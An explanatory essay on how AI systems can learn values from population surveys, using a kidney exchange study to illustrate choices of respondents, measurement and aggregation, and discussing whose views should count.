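# Whose values an AI system should learn from a population survey, and how respondents' knowledge shapes the result

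## How an AI system can take its values from a survey

Researchers can ask doctors and members of the public which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In an example from *AI Methods in Bioethics* (Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, 2020), Patient A is 34, has two dependents and used to have three alcoholic drinks a day, while Patient B is 46, has one dependent and has no history of drinking. Doctors can estimate how long each patient would live with the kidney, but medical knowledge cannot settle whether dependents or past drinking should count.

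Algorithms already help decide who receives a donated kidney. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, report that roughly 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for one. In a kidney exchange, where patients swap willing but incompatible donors, there are too many possible combinations for a person to work through. An algorithm that favours some patients over others needs a rule about who comes first. A committee often supplies this rule, in a way that Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, describe as opaque and ad hoc.

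An AI system can also take its values from a survey. Researchers ask many people what should happen in hard cases, fit a statistical model to the answers, and let the system act on the model. Because the respondents' answers set the system's values, somebody still has to decide who the respondents should be, including whether patients on the kidney transplant waiting list should answer instead of the general public or alongside it. Another problem is that most respondents know little about kidney disease.

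### Three ways of giving a system values

In a top-down approach, programmers write a general rule and the system applies it to the facts of each case. The rule "Give the kidney to whoever will gain the most years of life" would probably favour Patient A unless the drinking had done a lot of damage. But someone else would give the kidney to whoever has waited longest, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg find it hard to see how anyone could justify one set of principles over its rivals, which they consider the biggest problem with the approach. Absolute rules are comparatively easy to program, but they produce verdicts that most people reject. For example, Kant seems to have held that lying is wrong even when only a lie will save a friend from an assassin. Lists that allow exceptions, such as the medical ethicists' autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice, are more plausible but much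 harder to turn into code, because "justice" is too vague for a program and the list has no rule for resolving conflicts between its principles.

The bottom-up approach starts from cases. In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's sketch, perhaps 1,000 people each describe perhaps 100 moral problems in their own words and mark which option is wrong, then judge problems that others wrote. Researchers train a neural network on 90% of the scenarios and check its predictions on the remaining 10%. They don't tell the network which features matter, so they don't have to defend a moral theory. The method needs a huge amount of data, because any word in a description might turn out to be predictive. The network also cannot produce an explanation that a patient would recognise as a reason, which is a serious defect in a system that decides who gets a kidney.

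The kidney researchers therefore prefer a hybrid. They first ask people which facts about a patient should and should not affect the decision. After removing duplicates and vague wording, they have a list of morally relevant features, meaning facts that should affect the decision, or that respondents think should. They then create pairs of patients in which some features favor one patient and some favor the other, ask who should get the kidney, and infer from the choices how much weight each feature has. They infer the weights because people seem to be better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much each should count when they conflict. In the team's preliminary surveys, the vast majority of respondents wanted race, religion and wealth left out, and almost all wanted urgency and time on the waiting list included. They disagreed about whether criminal records and dependents should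 count, so Patient A's two dependents are a disputed advantage.

*Artificial Morality*, by Allen, Smit and Wallach, already divided the approaches this way in 2005. The hybrid is less neutral than it may look, because researchers edit the list of features, may add some that philosophers have proposed, and decide what "old" or "heavy drinker" will mean in the questions. Even if they leave race off the list, it can still affect the result, since a postcode can carry much of the same information. One weight per feature may also be too simple. Many people count dependent children in a parent's favour, but might not if the parent has a conviction for child abuse. Freedman and colleagues recommend the method for narrow domains where it is clear which features matter. Kidney allocation is arguably such a domain, but open-ended conversation with a chatbot is not, and developers use surveys differently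 for systems of that kind.

In an allocation algorithm, survey answers set the weights, which are numbers that determine how much a patient or a feature counts. Freedman and colleagues used their weights only to break ties between equally large sets of transplants. For a language model, developers can turn survey answers into written principles, as *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) set out to do with public input. Or they can train a scoring model on people's ratings of the language model's replies and use it to steer the language model.

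### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Anyone who designs an AI system to learn values from a survey must make three decisions, which Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls standing, measurement and aggregation. A person has standing if the system learns from their views. Measurement is the procedure for obtaining each person's views, and aggregation is the rule for combining them into one view that the system can act on. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list nearly the same decisions for language models: which people give feedback, in what format, and how developers combine it.

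A small example shows that each decision can change who gets the kidney. Conitzer and colleagues give 23 rankings of three unnamed options, which here stand for Patients A and B from above and a third, Patient C, whose skin cancer is in remission.

| Number of respondents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
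| 2 | C | B | A |

Three methods of aggregating the same survey answers each give the kidney to a different patient. The Borda count gives a patient two points for each first place and one for each second place. C scores 25, B 24 and A 20, so C gets the kidney. Instant runoff removes the patient with the fewest first places, which is C with six, and passes those six votes to each voter's next choice. A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head majorities, which here form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. It discards the narrowest of these results, A over B, so B wins.

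Suppose the designer still uses the Borda count but changes who has standing, leaving out the nine people who put B first because they live outside the region that the hospital serves. Among the remaining 14 people, A scores 20, C 16 and B 6, so the kidney goes to A.

Measurement can also change the result. Suppose the survey includes the nine again, keeps the Borda count, and gives every respondent a doctor's estimate of C's prognosis before asking. If the estimate changes only the rankings of the two people in the bottom row, who now place B ahead of C, B rises to 26, C falls to 23, and B gets the kidney.

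The example is deliberately close, because none of these changes would have mattered if nearly everyone had agreed. Baum accepts that aggregation is irrelevant where measurement finds consensus, but such disagreements do occur. Around 2020 the United States was redesigning lung allocation around a single score for each patient, built from weighted attributes. UNOS, the non-profit that then ran the national transplant network, describes two ways of finding the weights. Analysts inferred the priorities implicit in existing policy from thousands of past allocation runs, and they also asked the network's lung committee and the wider transplant community for their priorities. In the exercise that UNOS (2021) later presented for kidneys and pancreases, participants compare two attributes at a time and say how much more important one is. OPTN (2020), the network itself, recorded in a lung meeting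 summary that existing policy, the committee's answers and the community's answers had produced different weights.

The gap between committee and community reflects their different standing. The gap between past policy and the exercises is harder to interpret, because both the method and the people whose judgments produced the numbers changed. Weights like these have a large effect on who is offered an organ. In the committee's final results, which OPTN (2021) published in rounded form, being a child counted for 31% of the score, survival on the waiting list for 29% and survival after the transplant for 13%. Efficiency in placing the organ counted for 6%, but one of the alternatives the committee sent for modelling raised that to 40%.

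How values are measured can change the result even for a single person. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from a questionnaire would save energy, and either measurement could be taken as her true view. Skorburg and colleagues expect the same gap between stated views and choices in kidney surveys, where respondents may say that religion should not count and then choose between patients as if it did. They would correct the model towards what people say. That seems right for religion, because most respondents themselves reject its influence, but the data don't determine which measurement to trust, so researchers have to decide.

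### Why designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI

Baum argues that an AI system cannot work out for itself whose views to learn and how to combine them. A process for finding society's view can address the question of standing (whose views count), but it needs an initial set of participants to do so, and the answer may depend on who they are. Democracies face the same problem when they decide who gets to vote on who gets to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. An AI that polled people about who should be in the poll would have to start with a list of people chosen by its designer.

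Developers who don't decide how to weight people's values end up weighting them by accident, through the system's design. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who interacted with it, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities. In effect, the design gave the most weight to those who wrote most often, though probably no one at Microsoft thought of this as an aggregation rule.

Developers of language models commonly show people two replies, ask which is better, and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the answers. This statistical model gives each option *i* a score *p_i*, such that the chance of choosing *i* over *j* is *p_i* / (*p_i* + *p_j*). It treats disagreement as noise around one shared scale of quality. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people really do disagree, the fitted scores rank replies exactly as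 the Borda count would, given unlimited data and a separate score for every reply. The Borda count favours options that are widely acceptable over options that some people love and others hate. The model would put Patient C first if it were fitted to every pairwise choice in the table above. Many developers first reduce each pair to its majority winner. This preprocessing step changes the voting rule, because replies are then ranked by how many head-to-head contests they win.

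Baum's argument still allows a designer to share these decisions with others, by adopting a legislature's definition of who counts or letting respondents revise the rules later. Baum also grants that learning from society reduces how far designers impose their own views, which is one of the reasons people give for doing it. But the argument does rule out calling the output "society's view" without saying whose answers were used and what rule combined them. This looks logically sound to the extent that people differ, and only evidence can show how much they do. Top-down systems need similar decisions. A program that maximises welfare needs a decision on whether future generations count, which is very like a decision about standing. Baum concludes that such decisions can matter more than the choice between surveying people and programming a principle.

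### Who answers, and what they know

A designer can rarely ask everyone whose views she has decided to count, so she asks a sample. A representative sample is chosen to match a population in stated respects, such as age, sex and region. A convenience sample consists of people who are easy to reach, such as paid online workers or visitors to a website. When OpenAI wanted public views on AI risk in June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* drew on 1,000 "demographically representative Americans". Freedman and colleagues used paid online workers, who ranged widely in age, politics and schooling, but warned that such workers may not represent the general population. A sample can be varied without matching the population, as in OpenAI's 2025 exercise, whose roughly 1,000 recruits lived in 19 countries but all had to read English, and about a third lived in the United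 States.

A representative sample matches its population only on the traits that someone checked. A sample that matches a country in age and region may include almost no one who has been on dialysis. Even a sample that matched the country in every respect would represent the wrong population if the people with the best claim to be heard were, for example, the patients on the transplant waiting list.

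What respondents know is a separate matter from who they are. A respondent's raw judgment is the answer she gives with whatever knowledge she has, and her informed judgment is the answer she gives, or would give, once she knows and understands the relevant facts. Skin cancer in remission is a good test of this distinction, because it sounds alarming and few lay people could state the outlook for someone who has had it. Freedman and colleagues used it in their survey, and they say that whoever makes such judgments for a real kidney exchange should have access to expert advice on that outlook.

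Two people can therefore disagree because they believe different facts or because they hold different values. Suppose one respondent refuses Patient C the kidney because she assumes that the cancer will soon return. If she learns that it probably won't, she changes her answer, but her values have not changed. Another respondent prefers a 30-year-old to a 70-year-old because the younger patient has more life to gain, while his neighbour thinks that every patient has an equal claim whatever their age. These two can agree on every medical detail and still disagree about who should get the kidney.

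A model fitted to raw judgments treats informed and misinformed choices alike. If 60 of 100 respondents choose Patient B over Patient C, the Bradley-Terry model gives B a score one and a half times C's, whether the 60 understood C's prognosis or had it badly wrong. To separate the two cases, researchers need more data than the choices themselves. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest testing what respondents know, or varying how much information they get (none, some, a moderate amount or a lot) and comparing the answers. If a respondent's answer changes, and she agrees that the new fact is relevant, her first answer depended on not knowing it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. It may reflect her values, or she may not have taken in what she was told.

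## A worked case: the kidney exchange study

The study by Freedman and colleagues starts with an open question about what should count and ends with an algorithm that allocates simulated kidneys, so readers can trace each decision to its effect on patients. The team first asked 100 people which facts about a patient should matter. They then asked 289 other people to choose between imaginary patients, turned the choices into a score for each kind of patient, and used the scores in a simulated kidney exchange. They did this work between autumn 2016 and summer 2017.

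### Why a kidney exchange has to break ties

A kidney exchange matches pairs, each consisting of a patient and a willing donor whose blood or tissue type is incompatible. In the simplest swap, the donor in each of two pairs gives a kidney to the patient in the other. Longer cycles work the same way, but surgeons have to do all the transplants in a cycle at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out once their own patient had a kidney. Exchanges therefore typically cap cycles at two to four pairs. Many also use chains, which start with a donor who gives to a stranger and asks for nothing in return.

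An algorithm searches for the combination of swaps that gives kidneys to the most patients, and often more than one combination does. In a version of the team's example, Ruth and Tom both have blood type B, and each has a donor with type A. The only other patient in the pool is Maria, who has type A and a donor with type B. Maria's pair can swap with Ruth's pair or with Tom's, but not with both, because Maria's donor will give only one kidney. Two patients get a transplant either way, so if the algorithm only counts transplants, details of the software determine whether Ruth or Tom gets the kidney.

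Most real exchanges decide who comes first by giving each possible transplant a weight. When Freedman and colleagues wrote, the US weights depended on factors including which hospital had registered the pair and whether the patient had ever donated an organ. The team wanted to find out whether a survey could set the weights in a more principled way.

### Which features should count

The 100 respondents in the first survey were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each received $0.85. They read a short description of the kidney waiting list and imagined a country writing a new policy for it. They then listed at least four factors that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and at least four that it ought not to.

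Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. They dropped features that the US algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility. They also dropped any category that more people wanted to exclude than include, which ruled out race. Eight categories remained.

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that depends on behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
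| General health, apart from kidney disease | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected length and quality of life after surgery | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude, including readiness for surgery | 6 | 0 |

The team kept the top three because mentions dropped sharply after the third, from 44 to 18. The rest of the study therefore leaves out dependents, although more than three times as many respondents wanted them considered as wanted them excluded.

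These counts show what came to respondents' minds, not what they would have said if asked directly. Freedman and colleagues point out that perhaps 30 respondents would have agreed that criminal records should count, but that few thought of them in a survey about health policy. Freedman's undergraduate thesis, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (2017), is less careful. It reports that 69% of respondents wanted criminal records included, but that is nine of only 13 mentions.

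Age has a different problem, because the survey used it as the example of a factor someone might list. The team accept that this probably raised the count. The same example appeared on the "ought not" page, so it can't easily explain why so many more people wanted age considered than excluded. But the "ought" page came first, and someone who had just listed age was unlikely to list it again on the next page.

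### Choosing between two patients

The team represented each broad category with a single fact that had two possible values, so that people could compare patients. Age became 30 or 70. Behaviour became one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, always before the diagnosis, because drinking afterwards disqualifies a patient from the waiting list. General health became "no other major health problems" or "skin cancer in remission". Freedman explains in her thesis that she made the younger patients 30 rather than 20 so that the heavy drinkers among them would be old enough to drink legally.

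Three features with two values each make eight patient profiles, which form 28 pairs. In the second survey, 289 new Mechanical Turk workers judged all 28 pairs in random order, producing 8,092 comparisons. They read that the two patients had joined the list at the same time, came from the same neighbourhood and were both compatible with the kidney, then clicked on the patient who should get it. The next table shows how often respondents chose each profile when it appeared, and the score that the team later calculated from their choices.

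| Patient profile | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, one drink a month, no other problems | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, one drink a month, cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, five drinks a day, no other problems | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70, one drink a month, no other problems | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, five drinks a day, cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, one drink a month, cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
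| 70, five drinks a day, no other problems | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70, five drinks a day, cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Age mattered most to respondents, then drinking, then cancer. When choosing between a young patient with cancer in remission and a young heavy drinker, 201 respondents chose the patient with cancer and 88 chose the drinker. The team warn that this order may not hold for other habits and illnesses, such as drinking soda or a skin cancer that is not in remission. That seems right, since alcohol was the only behaviour the study covered, and at only two levels.

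The position of the patients on the screen made little difference. Half of the respondents saw each pair in reverse order, and in Freedman's thesis the scores from the two halves never differ by more than 0.016. But respondents spent less than 15 seconds on each pair, since they took seven minutes on average for the whole survey, which also asked them to explain their strategy and answer questions about themselves.

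I would worry more about something the survey left out, which is a way to say that neither patient should come first.

A respondent who thought a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old had an equal claim still had to pick one, and the model counted that pick as a preference. Fourteen of the 289 respondents chose the bottom profile over the top one. They may have clicked carelessly or held an unusual view, and we cannot tell which from their choices alone.

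### From choices to scores

Freedman and colleagues turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. In this model, P(*i* over *j*), the chance that a respondent chooses patient *i* over patient *j*, is *p_i* / (*p_i* + *p_j*), where *p_i* is patient *i*'s score. They illustrated it with three patients, *a*, *b* and *c*, and 100 respondents for each pair. Suppose 63 choose *a* over *b*, 72 choose *a* over *c*, and 58 choose *b* over *c*. If *a*'s score is set at 1.00, the best-fitting scores are 0.57 for *b* and 0.40 for *c*. Only the ratios between scores matter, so doubling all three would leave the probabilities unchanged.

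With these scores the model predicts 64, 71 and 59 choices instead of 63, 72 and 58. It can't match all three figures exactly because it has only two numbers to adjust once *a*'s score is fixed. Lowering *a*'s score would bring the first prediction closer to the data but push the second further away.

"Best-fitting" means that these scores make the observed answers as probable as possible. If *w_ij* is the number of times that *i* beat *j*, the probability of all the answers together is the product of P(*i* over *j*) raised to the power *w_ij*, taken over every ordered pair. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives one condition for each patient:

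total wins of *i* = sum over all *j* of *n_ij* × *p_i* / (*p_i* + *p_j*)

Here *n_ij* is the number of times respondents compared *i* with *j*. The right-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts, so the fitted scores have to reproduce each patient's total wins. In the example, *a* won 63 + 72 = 135 times, and the model predicts 64 + 71 = 135. The predictions for individual contests can be wrong as long as the totals match. When every pair comes up equally often, as in the kidney survey, the scores therefore rank patients by total wins, as the Borda count does.

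### A reversal that is probably a misprint

The team call the scores in the table above direct estimates, because each of the eight profiles gets its own score. They also made an attribute-based estimate, which gives each of the three features a weight and calculates every profile's score from those weights. This needs fewer numbers and could score a combination of features that no respondent had seen. But it assumes that a feature always has the same effect, so that cancer lowers a 70-year-old's score by the same proportion as a 30-year-old's.

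In the published article, the two estimates seem to disagree about the young patient with cancer and the young heavy drinker. The direct scores are 0.236 for the patient with cancer and 0.103 for the drinker, while the attribute-based scores are 0.132 for the patient with cancer and 0.291 for the drinker. If the disagreement were real, the choice of statistical model would decide which of the two patients came first.

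The attribute-based estimates are almost certainly printed in the wrong order. In these estimates, each disadvantage multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor. According to the row labels, the factor is 0.291 for heavy drinking and 0.132 for cancer, so a young patient with both should score 0.291 × 0.132, or 0.038. The article instead gives that patient 0.089, and gives 0.038 to the 70-year-old who has neither disadvantage. The figures would be consistent if the column is in order of profile number, from 1 to 8, while the rows are in order of popularity, which puts profile 3 before 2, 5 before 4 and 7 before 6.

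| Patient profile | Attribute-based score as printed | Score in order of profile number |
|---|---|---|
| 30, one drink a month, no other problems | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, one drink a month, cancer in remission | 0.132 | 0.291 |
| 30, five drinks a day, no other problems | 0.291 | 0.132 |
| 70, one drink a month, no other problems | 0.038 | 0.089 |
| 30, five drinks a day, cancer in remission | 0.089 | 0.038 |
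| 70, one drink a month, cancer in remission | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| 70, five drinks a day, no other problems | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| 70, five drinks a day, cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The raw counts for all 28 pairs, which Freedman lists in her thesis, also support the reordered column. Respondents chose the lighter drinker 78% of the time when two patients differed in drinking, and the patient without cancer 66% of the time when they differed in cancer. Heavy drinking should therefore lower a patient's score more than cancer does, as it does in the reordered column but not in the printed one. With the labels corrected, both estimates rank the eight profiles identically. The simulations used the direct scores, so the labeling error did not affect them.

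The counts include a real example of a modelling choice that changes the order. Suppose Ruth is 70, drinks once a month and has no other health problems, while Tom is 30, drank heavily and has skin cancer in remission. Respondents preferred Tom's profile by 151 to 138, but Ruth's direct score is about twice his. The model predicts that 66% of people would choose her, when only 48% did.

Ruth gets the higher score because the model has to match total wins, and her total depends heavily on the other profiles in the survey. She won 807 of 867 comparisons with other 70-year-olds, who all drank more, had cancer in remission, or both. Tom won only 57 of 867 comparisons with other 30-year-olds, who were all better off than he was in at least one respect and worse off in none. These comparisons are weak evidence of how people would choose between Ruth and Tom, but they determine which of the two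 scores higher.

A designer who instead ranked the profiles by head-to-head majorities would put Tom ahead of Ruth. That ranking would sort patients by age, then by drinking, then by cancer, so every 30-year-old would come before every 70-year-old. Tom's lead of 13 votes out of 289 could easily be chance, so the survey doesn't establish that most people would favour him. It gives even less support to the model's prediction of a comfortable majority for Ruth.

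### How the scores enter the matching

The adapted algorithm runs in two steps. It first treats all patients equally and finds the largest number of them who can receive a kidney, which the team call *Q*. It then searches again, this time for the solution with the highest total score among those that still give kidneys to at least *Q* patients. In formal terms, it maximises

sum over cycles and chains *c* of (total score of the patients in *c*) × *x_c*

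where *x_c* is 1 if the solution uses *c* and 0 if it doesn't. Each pair can take part in at most one cycle or chain, and the number of matched patients can't fall below *Q*. In the small exchange with Ruth, Tom and Maria, *Q* is two. Maria gets a kidney in both solutions, so only the scores of the other two matter, and Ruth gets the kidney.

The scores can never reduce the number of transplants in a round. The algorithm chooses a three-way swap over a two-way swap, whoever the patients are. Freedman and colleagues imposed this restriction because they had only asked people to choose between one patient and another, so they didn't know whether people would put one patient from the top profile before two or three from a lower one.

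The restriction matters because the scores would give extreme answers if they were used to measure what a life is worth. Four young patients with cancer in remission have a total score of 0.945, less than the 1.000 of a single patient from the top profile. It would take more than 360 patients from the bottom profile to outweigh that one patient. A high score means that respondents nearly always chose the profile, which they can do even if they think the difference between the patients is small. Freedman suggests in her thesis that a later survey could ask about groups of different sizes, which would produce weights that could govern such trade-offs.

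### What changed in the simulations

The team simulated an exchange in which pairs arrive and leave each day and the algorithm matches those who remain. Each match had a 50% chance of going ahead, since many real matches fail when a surgeon rejects the organ or a late test finds an incompatibility. They modelled the pool on the US exchange run by UNOS where they could, and on the general US population otherwise. They ran 20 five-year simulations with each algorithm.

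The algorithms with and without the survey scores each matched about 62% of pairs overall. The totals could have differed, because the patients who get a kidney today affect who is left to match tomorrow. Every profile had roughly a 62% chance of a match without the scores, but the algorithm that used them matched patients from the top profile nearly twice as often as patients from the bottom one.

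Nearly all of this effect fell on patients who were hard to match because of blood type. Patients with type O can only receive a kidney from a type O donor, and donors with type AB can only give to type AB patients. Pairs with a type O patient, a type AB donor or both have few possible swaps and often compete for the same one. Among these pairs, a high score substantially raised a patient's chances and a low score cut them. Among all other pairs, the two algorithms matched patients at roughly equal rates. The survey would barely affect a 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type but could greatly reduce the chance of a match for one with type O, even though no respondent had considered blood type.

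The team expect this pattern to hold in a real exchange because they see no obvious reason it wouldn't. The scarcity explanation makes their expectation plausible. The size of the effect is less certain, since it depends on how often ties arise and who is in the pool.

In another experiment, Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with numbers that kept the same order but were almost equal, from 1 for the top profile to 0.993 for the bottom one. The results barely changed, and other weights with the same order also made little difference. They wrote on a project poster that the order matters but the differences don't.

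The size of the scores can matter in principle. Suppose one solution would help a patient from the top profile and one from the bottom, while another would help two young light drinkers with cancer in remission. The first solution wins by 1.003 to 0.473 under the original scores, but the second wins by 1.998 to 1.993 under the nearly equal ones. Such cases evidently had little influence on the overall results. This is mostly good news for a designer, because a survey that gets the order of the profiles right can be imprecise about the gaps between their scores. But a close call like the one between Ruth and Tom deserves more attention than its 13-vote margin suggests, because reversing two profiles can affect who gets a kidney.

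### The authors' own limits

Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and do not recommend using its weights in a real exchange. One of them, the computer scientist John Dickerson, said in The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney?* that he didn't think any of the team wanted to crowdsource organ allocation entirely. The team presents the study as contributing a method for combining preferences, and concludes that there is no fundamental technical obstacle to that method. A real exchange would need to describe patients using features with more than two values, so that it could also score a 50-year-old who has two drinks a week. In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) reanalyzed the same survey answers with a model that lets preferences differ between people.

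The respondents were a convenience sample. According to Freedman's thesis, almost half were between 26 and 35, and almost three-quarters were white. People close in age to the younger patients were therefore heavily represented in a survey where age turned out to matter most. This may have affected the result, but the published totals don't break the answers down by age.

For a real exchange, the team would want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to help set the weights. They admit that the right mix is unclear, since medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much a patient's small children should count. Medical training would help with judging skin cancer, since respondents had no expert to ask about the outlook. A respondent who misjudged that outlook could distort the scores of all eight profiles, because each score depends on comparisons with the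 others.

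## Which population's views should count

For a real kidney exchange, Freedman and colleagues would want to consult people with very different claims to be heard. Patients have a claim because they may die if the algorithm doesn't match them with a donor, and surgeons because they know what a transplant can achieve. The taxpayers who fund public hospitals may also have a claim, and neither patients nor surgeons are typical of them.

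An argument that works for a kidney exchange may fail for another system. Baum describes a self-driving car whose owner chooses how it drives. Driving faster saves the occupants time but uses more energy and increases pollution for almost everyone else. He cites a 2016 study by Mersky and Samaras, which found that the energy efficiency of self-driving cars varied by 13% depending on how they were programmed, a difference that would add up to a large amount of energy across a global fleet.

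| Candidate population | Kidney exchange | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Programmers of the matching algorithm | Engineers at the car company |
| Users | Transplant centres | Owners and other occupants |
| Experts | Surgeons, kidney specialists, medical ethicists | Traffic engineers, climate scientists |
| Citizens of a country | Everyone who might fund, need or donate a kidney there | Everyone in the country where the car is sold |
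| Those affected | Patients, donors and their families | Occupants, plus anyone whom the pollution harms, in any country or generation |
| All of humanity | Everyone alive | Everyone alive |

### Why ask society at all?

Baum finds three reasons someone might want an AI system to follow society's values instead of its designers'. One, which he calls the procedural justification, is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so it would be unfair for designers to impose their own ethics on everyone else. This favours asking kidney patients and donors, and the people who have to live with the car's pollution.

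Under the abstention justification, designers who would rather not work through ethical questions leave them to society. This gives designers no reason to prefer one population to another, since any population could answer the questions for them. Designers also can't avoid ethics entirely this way, because choosing whom to ask is an ethical decision.

The wise crowd justification is that many people's views produce better results than one person's. Baum treats this as an empirical claim that depends partly on whether individual errors cancel out. He also repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that large parts of humanity may have "base or evil preferences", in which case asking more people could make the results worse. Designers who want good judgment should ask whichever group judges best, which might include no patients.

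Baum sees a tension between the procedural and wise crowd justifications. Suppose a designer says that the public's weights are better than her own. If "better" means "better according to the public", her claim is circular. If she means that the public's weights would save more years of life, she has chosen years of life as the standard without asking anyone, which the procedural justification was supposed to prevent.

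Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that most people agree that ignorance, confusion and bias spoil a moral judgment, and criticise their opponents for all three. A designer can therefore call one set of answers better than another because it has fewer of these faults, without imposing an outside standard on anyone. But this can't help her choose between two well-informed and careful populations that disagree about whether a patient's age should count.

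### Developers, users and experts

The best argument for letting developers use their own values is that they can't avoid ethical choices, even if they run a survey, and that a principle they choose can protect people whom a survey would miss, such as future generations. On this view, developers should choose a good principle and defend it openly.

The first of these claims is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. A developer who decides that patients should set the weights has made an ethical choice, but she hasn't decided whether heavy drinkers should wait longer. The claim about protection holds if developers choose a good principle, but they may not. A car company, for example, might favor the people who buy its cars over the people who live beside the road, because it earns its money from the buyers. Baum also notes that AI developers are disproportionately men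 from certain backgrounds. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2004 that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

Users have a better claim where a system is their own property and affects mainly them. It seems natural for the owner of a self-driving car to decide how it drives, since she paid for it and rides in it, but ownership doesn't normally include a right to harm other people, and others bear the pollution from her speed. Many owners will never choose a setting, and if the car learns its default from the habits of those who do, it learns only from people who gain from speed. The users of a kidney exchange are the transplant centres, which have a similar conflict of interest because each has its own patients in the pool.

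The argument for experts is that they know more than the public, and that people who know more make better moral judgments. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose who would receive a kidney from a donor killed in a car crash. He was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. Hospital ethics committees work in better conditions, but they rarely have time to review everything, and they risk groupthink.

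These problems come mostly from when and how hospitals ask experts, and a survey of rested surgeons would avoid many of them. The more serious objection is that expertise doesn't improve the moral judgment itself. A surgeon's training doesn't settle how much dependents should count, and a traffic engineer can calculate how much energy a car saves by slowing down, but not how many minutes of the owner's time that energy is worth. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that expert committees often have different values from the local community, and that the public can have different but valid concerns. *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference* warns that deferring to supposed ethical experts can entrench their prejudices, but it also denies that the most popular conclusion is always the most justified. Experts seem best placed to supply the facts that other people need to make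 the moral judgments.

### Citizens

*CRISPR, APGAR and Cancer Screening* argues for counting citizens' views because every decision about introducing or regulating a medical technology involves hidden claims about what matters as well as claims of fact. Even APGAR scores, which hospital staff use to assess newborn babies, involve both. Basic democratic norms imply that the values behind these decisions should ultimately be the public's.

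It is hard to deny that kidney weights involve values, but that does not show why the values should be the public's. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that the public pays for public hospitals, which gives it some right to have its values represented, and that people may be less inclined to support a hospital that ignores them. But payment is a poor guide to who should count, since children pay no income tax and many foreign residents do. The risk of losing support gives a hospital a reason to find out what the public thinks, but not necessarily to obey it. Even if the weights should rest on the public's values, researchers may not need a survey to find them. *CRISPR, APGAR and Cancer Screening* treats the use of actual public engagement as a separate question.

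Citizens have a fairly good claim in the kidney exchange, because any of them might need a kidney or want to give one. The argument is much weaker for the car, because pollution crosses borders. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) illustrates the problem with an imagined referendum on where the United States should test nuclear weapons. Fallout from a test in Nevada would harm only Americans, but the wind would carry fallout from a test near the border into Mexico, so American citizens vote for the border. If only citizens should have a say, this result is perfectly democratic, and even better than testing in Nevada.

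### Everyone whom a decision affects

The obvious remedy is to give the Mexicans a say. Fung and Gray argue in *All-Affected Principle* that everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Warren (2017) explains the appeal of this rule in *The All Affected Interests Principle*. People who have no say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, such as patients on the waiting list, are likely to be subject to forces over which they have little or no control.

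Being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle someone to a say in it. *Thesis Proposal Review*, an ANU seminar abstract, gives an example in which Sherlock bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's offer of marriage. Mary's answer will affect Sherlock, but he has no right to a say in it. Similarly, a company that sells dialysis loses a customer whenever a patient gets a kidney, but nobody would ask the company to help set the weights. Arrhenius therefore limits the principle to people whom a decision affects in a relevant way, and suggests that relevance depends on their interests. Icelanders should have no say in the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but they should have one in which hair spray Waco's teachers use if it destroys the ozone layer. This seems right, but it means that a designer must decide which interests count before she can choose respondents.

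Another difficulty is how much say each person should have. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, contrasts an equal chance to take part with influence in proportion to a person's stakes. He thinks proportional influence fits better if democracy is a way of aggregating interests. In the case of the car, equal influence would let billions of people who each suffer a tiny amount of pollution outweigh the occupants, who each lose a noticeable amount of time. Proportional influence avoids this but requires someone to measure the stakes. In the kidney exchange, proportional influence would give patients far more say than taxpayers.

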